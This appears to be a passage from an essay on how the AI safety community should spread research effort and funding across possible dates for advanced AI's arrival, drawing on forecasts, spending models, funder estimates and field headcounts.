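Two of Delaney's considerations seem at first to contradict each other. The first, *firefighting*, applies to people who think catastrophe is unlikely, since most of the danger they do see may be on short timelines. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% probability with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and all other timelines an 80% probability with a 3% risk. Short timelines then account for 4 of the 6.4 percentage points of total risk, or more than 60%. If this person mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, they should focus on short timelines.

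*Playing to your outs* applies to people who think catastrophe is very likely. The phrase comes from card games, where a losing player assumes the next card will be one of the few that can still win. If people have almost no chance of preventing catastrophe on a short timeline, they might do more good by preparing for a long one, even if it's less likely.

Both pieces of advice follow from the logistic curve that Delaney mentions, an S-shaped curve for the chance of success. On this curve, the same small improvement in preparation raises the chance of success in proportion to S(1 − S), where S is now the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The gain is largest when S is 50% and very small when S is near 0% or 100%.

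| | Chance of success, short timeline | Chance of success, long timeline | S(1 − S), short | S(1 − S), long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 98% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 30% | 0.02 | 0.21 |

In these invented cases, the optimist gets about ten times as much from preparing for a short timeline as for a long one, and the reverse is true for the pessimist. For the pessimist, this would roughly cancel the advantage of working on short timelines if they were ten times as neglected. Two people with the same forecasts of when AI will arrive and how many others will help could therefore have good reason to work on different timelines.

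The pessimist still has to weight the value of effort in each scenario by its probability. If they think a short timeline is nine times as likely as a long one, the two options are almost equal again. They may also be wrong about the 2%, and if they give up on short timelines too readily and AI arrives soon, they will have planned for too long a timeline.

Levin and the commenters also give most of Delaney's other reasons for acting on shorter timelines. Delaney adds that plans are easier to change if AI comes late. In favor of acting on longer timelines, he notes that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, perhaps including certain international agreements, may succeed only after a long series of steps. Policy researchers who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them may do better by preparing for its successors.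 The best futures may also take longer to prepare for, though he shares Taylor and MacAskill's worry about China.

He finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger overall, and suggests that people should perhaps focus on the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is about 2033 on Ord's forecast and about 2028 on Kokotajlo's, as Ord reports it. Under the planning rule for unequal costs, choosing this date means treating being a year late as 2.3 times as bad as being a year early. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic. He thinks people should in principle weigh their impact across all timelines, and that someone at a leading AI company should focus on earlier dates than a secondary-school pupil with the same forecast.

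One of his readers wanted a more practical table, with specific projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. The table would also need to record how much effort each date is getting now, because leverage depends on it, and Delaney would like someone to find that out. Levin isn't sure that the field's present allocation is far from the one his weights imply. If the two are close, even a 44% share for the years before 2029 might not require many people to change what they are doing.

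## Spreading effort over several possible dates

Someone who knew how much effort each arrival date deserved would still have to decide who should do which work and what would make them change the plan.

Researchers who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive could hedge by giving some effort to less likely timeline scenarios, which would limit the loss if one of them occurs. Or they could bet by concentrating on one scenario and accepting a large loss if it doesn't occur. Given a 10% chance of rain, for example, a hiker who packs an umbrella is hedging, while a shopkeeper who spends the month's budget on umbrellas is betting.

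Ord argues in his Forethought essay that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against AI arriving early, by giving that possibility somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on the AI transition do this, and may even have started betting on early arrival.

Whether a thousand people who work only on early AI are betting on one date or hedging depends partly on what everyone else is doing. If the rest of the world ignores early AI, their work is a small hedge for humanity. But the rest of the world isn't doing much slow safety research either, so these people may be leaving humanity unprepared for late arrival. The right share of effort for early arrival also depends on how much effort will come later, as the formula p(1+R) showed.

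### Work that helps on any timeline

One way to hedge is to choose work that helps whenever powerful AI arrives. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists policies he had advocated for this reason: independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at leading AI companies. He calls these "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

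He also thinks they would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027. People who expect it that early may want more extreme measures, which they would regret if they were wrong about the date. Security strict enough to stop insiders would make work at AI companies very unpleasant, and the companies might later abandon it. Compulsory testing before release would slow development and could provoke opposition like that to California's safety bill in 2024. Dramatic demonstrations of misuse might persuade politicians, but if the danger didn't appear, those politicians would be harder to persuade next time.

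A policy that does no harm on any timeline may not be the best choice on any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild policy is worth 5 units whenever AI arrives, while a drastic one is worth 12 if AI comes early and −1 if it comes late. The drastic policy has the higher expected value once the chance of early arrival passes 46%. Whether a policy counts as "no regret" also depends on a person's other views. For example, more chips and electricity could bring AI sooner, which someone who wants more time to prepare would regret.

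Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, claims the same robustness for a far more drastic policy that her group campaigns for, an indefinite pause in the development of frontier models until it is safe to proceed. The demand doesn't depend on exactly how capable the models are, so she thinks it makes sense whether AI is coming quickly or slowly. She argues that anyone who changes plans with every new forecast has chosen too fragile a project. She has seen people act as if work counts only when it is finished by the median date. They give up work that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse.

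One critic agreed that people plan too much around a median year but disagreed that everyone already knows what to do. The critic said that most of the people who might make the most important decisions don't expect very capable AI within the decade, and that forecasts based on data had made governments pay attention. Elmore answered that forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble about dates. The critic replied that a specific forecast can also help people who see AI's arrival as vaguely inevitable and think they can do nothing about it.

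Elmore's point about abandoned projects is good regardless of one's views on a pause. Her claim that a pause campaign is robust is less convincing, because the campaign also needs lead time. A campaign that takes five years to win over a legislature will fail if AI arrives in two.

### Different dates for different people

A community can also divide the possible dates among its members, as Delaney suggests. In a note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill write, for example, that detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable if AI comes soon. Supporting candidates for state office is worth more if AI comes later, because the candidates then have time to move from a junior office to an influential one.

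Suppose an engineer at an AI company can do 10 units of useful work a year for either an early or a late arrival, while a student can do 1 unit for an early arrival or 8 for a late one. If both split their time equally, the early scenario gets 5.5 units and the late one gets 9. If the student instead works only on late arrival, and the engineer spends a tenth of her time on it and the rest on early arrival, the late scenario still gets 9 units and the early one rises to 9.

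So a community can prepare for a wide range of dates even if hardly any of its members do. Members don't have to believe that the date they prepare for is the most likely one. A student can prepare for 2045 while thinking AI will probably arrive by 2035.

The weakness is that nobody assigns the dates, so people tend to choose according to their own forecasts. A survey of 59 people at a February 2026 summit on existential risk suggests how strong this tendency is. Respondents whose median date for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned towards giving less. (The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.) If students and engineers all follow the same forecast, the community loses the benefit of their different abilities. Specialists may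 also find it hard to change, because someone who has spent ten years preparing for AGI in 2045 has a personal reason to dismiss signs that it will come sooner.

### Short-timeline work first

People can instead work on early AI scenarios now and switch to later ones if AI doesn't arrive early, relying on the option value Delaney describes. Taylor and MacAskill add that direct work on early scenarios builds a research community that could move on to other problems, though some work takes too long to postpone.

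This plan needs something to trigger the switch, and a date passing without transformative AI can be a poor signal. The table uses Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The last two columns are simple arithmetic, with the first period starting in March 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival, as forecast in early 2026 | Chance if AI hasn't arrived before the period starts | Equivalent chance per year |
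|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |

Someone with this forecast who reached January 2029 without transformative AI should give it a higher chance of arriving in the next year than they did in 2026. That yearly chance would not fall back to about its starting level until 2033. Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast, but the same can happen with any forecast that peaks a few years ahead. An uneventful year is a reason to switch only if it changes the forecast for later years, for instance because AI progress was slower than expected.

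Evidence about the speed of progress is therefore a better trigger, but people shouldn't react to every small change. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considers a funder who is unsure between a short timeline (median 2027) and a longer one (median 2039). If the funder's confidence in the short timeline changes by less than 10 percentage points, adjusting the spending plan gains little or nothing. Even a move from 40% to 60% makes very little difference. The funder's overall median is 2030 at 50% confidence and 2033 at 25%, so a 10-point change near 50% moves the median by only about a year.

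Cook's results for large changes are harder to use. In his summary, a funder who moves from near-certainty in the longer timeline to the short one gains 40%, while the opposite change gains 20%. This suggests planning for too late a date is the worse error. But in his detailed results, he says the largest gains go to people who were wrongly confident in the short timeline, particularly if making AI safe is hard. He is also less confident in these results than in his earlier work with Corlouer.

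A useful switching rule would specify a measurement, a threshold and an action. For example, a funder might stop starting five-year projects after two successive METR reports show AI progress at more than twice its historical rate, and resume after two reports show it below 1.3 times that rate. Requiring two reports guards against a single bad measurement, and the gap between the thresholds stops the funder from reversing its policy every few months.

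Organisations also take time to act on a trigger. According to *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its grant rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund meant to be less time-consuming, allowed two months between its August deadline and its recommendations. Manifund can make grants within days.

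Existing commitments slow the change further. If a funder makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year, a new policy affects only a third of its spending in the first year. A funder that followed Kokotajlo's forecasts through 2025 and 2026 would have changed its policy and then reversed it while most of its money was still going to projects chosen before the first change.

### Money and skills in reserve

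Funders can also save money until they know more about when AI will arrive. Cook and Corlouer's spending model, published on 24 October 2022, covers this choice. Its single funder starts with $4 billion for AI safety, which grows by 20% a year at first and more slowly later, and saves whatever it doesn't spend on research or on influence over AI developers. The aim is to maximise

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

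Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q(t) depends on the research and influence built up by then. The last factor reduces the weight of later years by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first.

Spending has steeply diminishing returns within each year. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's progress, and doubling spending on influence adds 15%. A fixed sum spent evenly over ten years therefore buys about five times as much research progress as the same sum spent in one year, ignoring interest. This is a serious weakness of holding money in reserve, since a funder who waits for clear signs of AI's arrival may have to spend almost all of it at once.

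The model recommends these approximate average spending rates for 2022–2030, as percentages of the funder's capital per year:

| Median arrival | Success is easy | Success is of medium difficulty | Success is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Where the last column shows a range, Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same case. They estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year, which was too slow in every case. The best schedule was usually 5–15% better than spending only the interest. The gain over continuing at the current rate is less clear, because one version of their summary gives 5–35% and another gives 15–50%.

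The recommended spending rate rises if other catastrophes are more likely and falls if the funder's capital grows more slowly. A rich funder should spend a larger percentage of its capital because it can quickly reach the steep part of the success curve, while a poor one should save until it can get there. Oddly, the recommended rate rises both when research has to happen in sequence and when many people can do it in parallel. Cook and Corlouer didn't explain why sequential research raises the rate, but they planned to look into it.

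They also tested a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can spend 10% of its money during a six-month alarm, the model's measure of success rises by 36% compared with having no alarm. A one-year alarm in which the funder can spend 20% raises the measure by 56%. This is the best case for a reserve, but it depends on an unmistakable warning, and Ord doubts there will be one. The alarm also raised the recommended rate of earlier spending, so the funder didn't save more beforehand.

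Reserves can also vanish. Cook and Corlouer estimated the starting capital as a share of the about $32 billion held by donors associated with effective altruism. More than half of that $32 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed with FTX the month after they published.

People can keep skills in reserve too. In Cook and Corlouer's second model, which suits individuals and teams better, they choose each year whether to build capacity or to "crunch", which means using that capacity for direct work. Cook points out that crunching often builds skills as well, so the choice may be less stark than it looks. But someone who keeps building general skills until AI is obviously near may never use them on the problem.

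### Funders who respond to one another

Cook and Corlouer assume that one funder controls all the money. So does *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, in which donors collectively choose a spending rate once a decade. A reviewer who had developed his own approach to the timing of spending thought Cook and Corlouer's model was largely on the right track if that assumption holds. If it doesn't, each funder has to predict how others will react to its decisions, and the problem becomes a game that quickly gets too hard to solve as people add realistic details.

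Cook called this a fair point, but thought the assumption worked well enough because AI safety funders share a goal. The reviewer also found errors he considered large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the fire alarm seemed to depend on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error mostly casts doubt on the 36% and 56% gains.

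The game matters because each funder's best split depends on what the other spends. Suppose two funders have one unit of money each, returns are logarithmic, and no later effort is coming. The first gives early arrival an 80% chance, and the second gives it 20%. Alone, the first would put 0.8 units into early arrival and 0.2 into late arrival, and the second would do the reverse. Together they have two units, and the first wants 1.6 of them spent on early arrival. It has only one, so it spends all of it there. The second spends all of its money on late arrival for the same reason, so each date gets one unit.

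Anyone who saw only the first funder's grants would think that funder was certain AI was coming soon. The first funder has no reason to change its grants until its probability of early arrival falls below 50%. A specialised funder's best choice can therefore stay the same even when its forecast changes a lot, as long as the other funder doesn't change its grants.

Funders can also undo each other's work. Suppose the rest of the field spends $60 million on quick projects and $20 million on slow ones, and a new funder adds $20 million for slow ones. If the others don't react, slow projects get $40 million. If the others decide that slow projects are now covered and move their own $20 million to quick ones, slow projects still get $20 million and quick projects get $80 million, so the new funder has in effect paid for quick projects. The new funder could reduce this risk by choosing slow projects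 that nobody else would have funded, or by asking the others what they plan to do.

The single-funder assumption was closer to the truth in 2025 than it is now. The estimates in *ai safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million. Its forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from nearly three quarters to a little over half. These figures are often best guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

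### Where the effort goes now

Nobody seems to have counted how much work is aimed at each arrival date. The nearest substitute is a count by research area. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists technical organisations with an estimate of their full-time staff and a main research area for each. Adding these up gives:

| Main research area | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
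| General or mixed research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluating AI models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 48 | 8% |

The non-technical list has about 220 people in governance, 160 in research, 80 in advocacy and 20 in forecasting.

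Theory most clearly needs a long time, and very few people work on it. It lost nearly half of them when MIRI closed its technical programme. According to the list, the programme had ten researchers and closed in 2024. Other areas, such as interpretability, can include both quick studies of a current model and research that will take decades.

Counts of published papers look similar. One project used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences since 2019, and identified 2,328 as AI safety research. Interpretability accounted for 28% of these and agent foundations for about 1%. The count leaves out a lot of AI safety work that was never submitted to these conferences.

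The same project found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the project could check had one. Outsiders have therefore started to supply some of the later effort that R represents, which strengthens the case for specialists to concentrate on early arrival. But the project didn't measure how much the outsiders' papers would help prevent a catastrophe.

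Field-building also continues. According to a forecast in a review of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's entire 2025 workforce.

Grants are harder to sort by research area because the bulletin lists them only by funder. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total, including money from companies and other governments. All of this is for alignment research, but we can infer little from that about the dates the projects are meant for.

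People who know the field disagree about whether it leans too far towards early AI. Ord thinks it does. So did one participant in a forum discussion, who thought the community's median forecast was about right but that the community did too little for the half of cases in which AI comes later. One of Ord's readers thought the opposite, and said he had seen almost no research reports on problems other than alignment that asked how to solve them if AI came soon. Another writer claimed that much current safety work is most useful if AI is more than 15 years away, and wanted more bipartisan political work, demonstrations for decision-makers and peaceful public campaigns.

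They may be describing different parts of the field, or classifying the same work differently. A report on how to share AI's benefits could look like long-timeline work to someone who expects it to take decades to influence a law, but like urgent preparation to its author. They may also expect different amounts of help later, and so want different shares of effort to go toward preparing for AI's early arrival.

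The headcounts also treat all researchers as equal. *have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom* (2026) claims that Anthropic now has a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, whereas only 40 of the 604 technical researchers on the 2025 list, or 7%, are at Anthropic. Hiring since 2025 could explain some of that gap, and so could the way the list was made. Its compiler looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation, and says the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be too low. One reader noticed that the compiler had revised past years' figures upwards, and asked whether the current total might be 50–100% too low.

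If Anthropic has most of the best researchers, the field depends heavily on one company still being a leader when transformative AI arrives. That assumption is reasonable for 2027 but risky for 2045, even if many of those researchers work on problems that would matter on either date.
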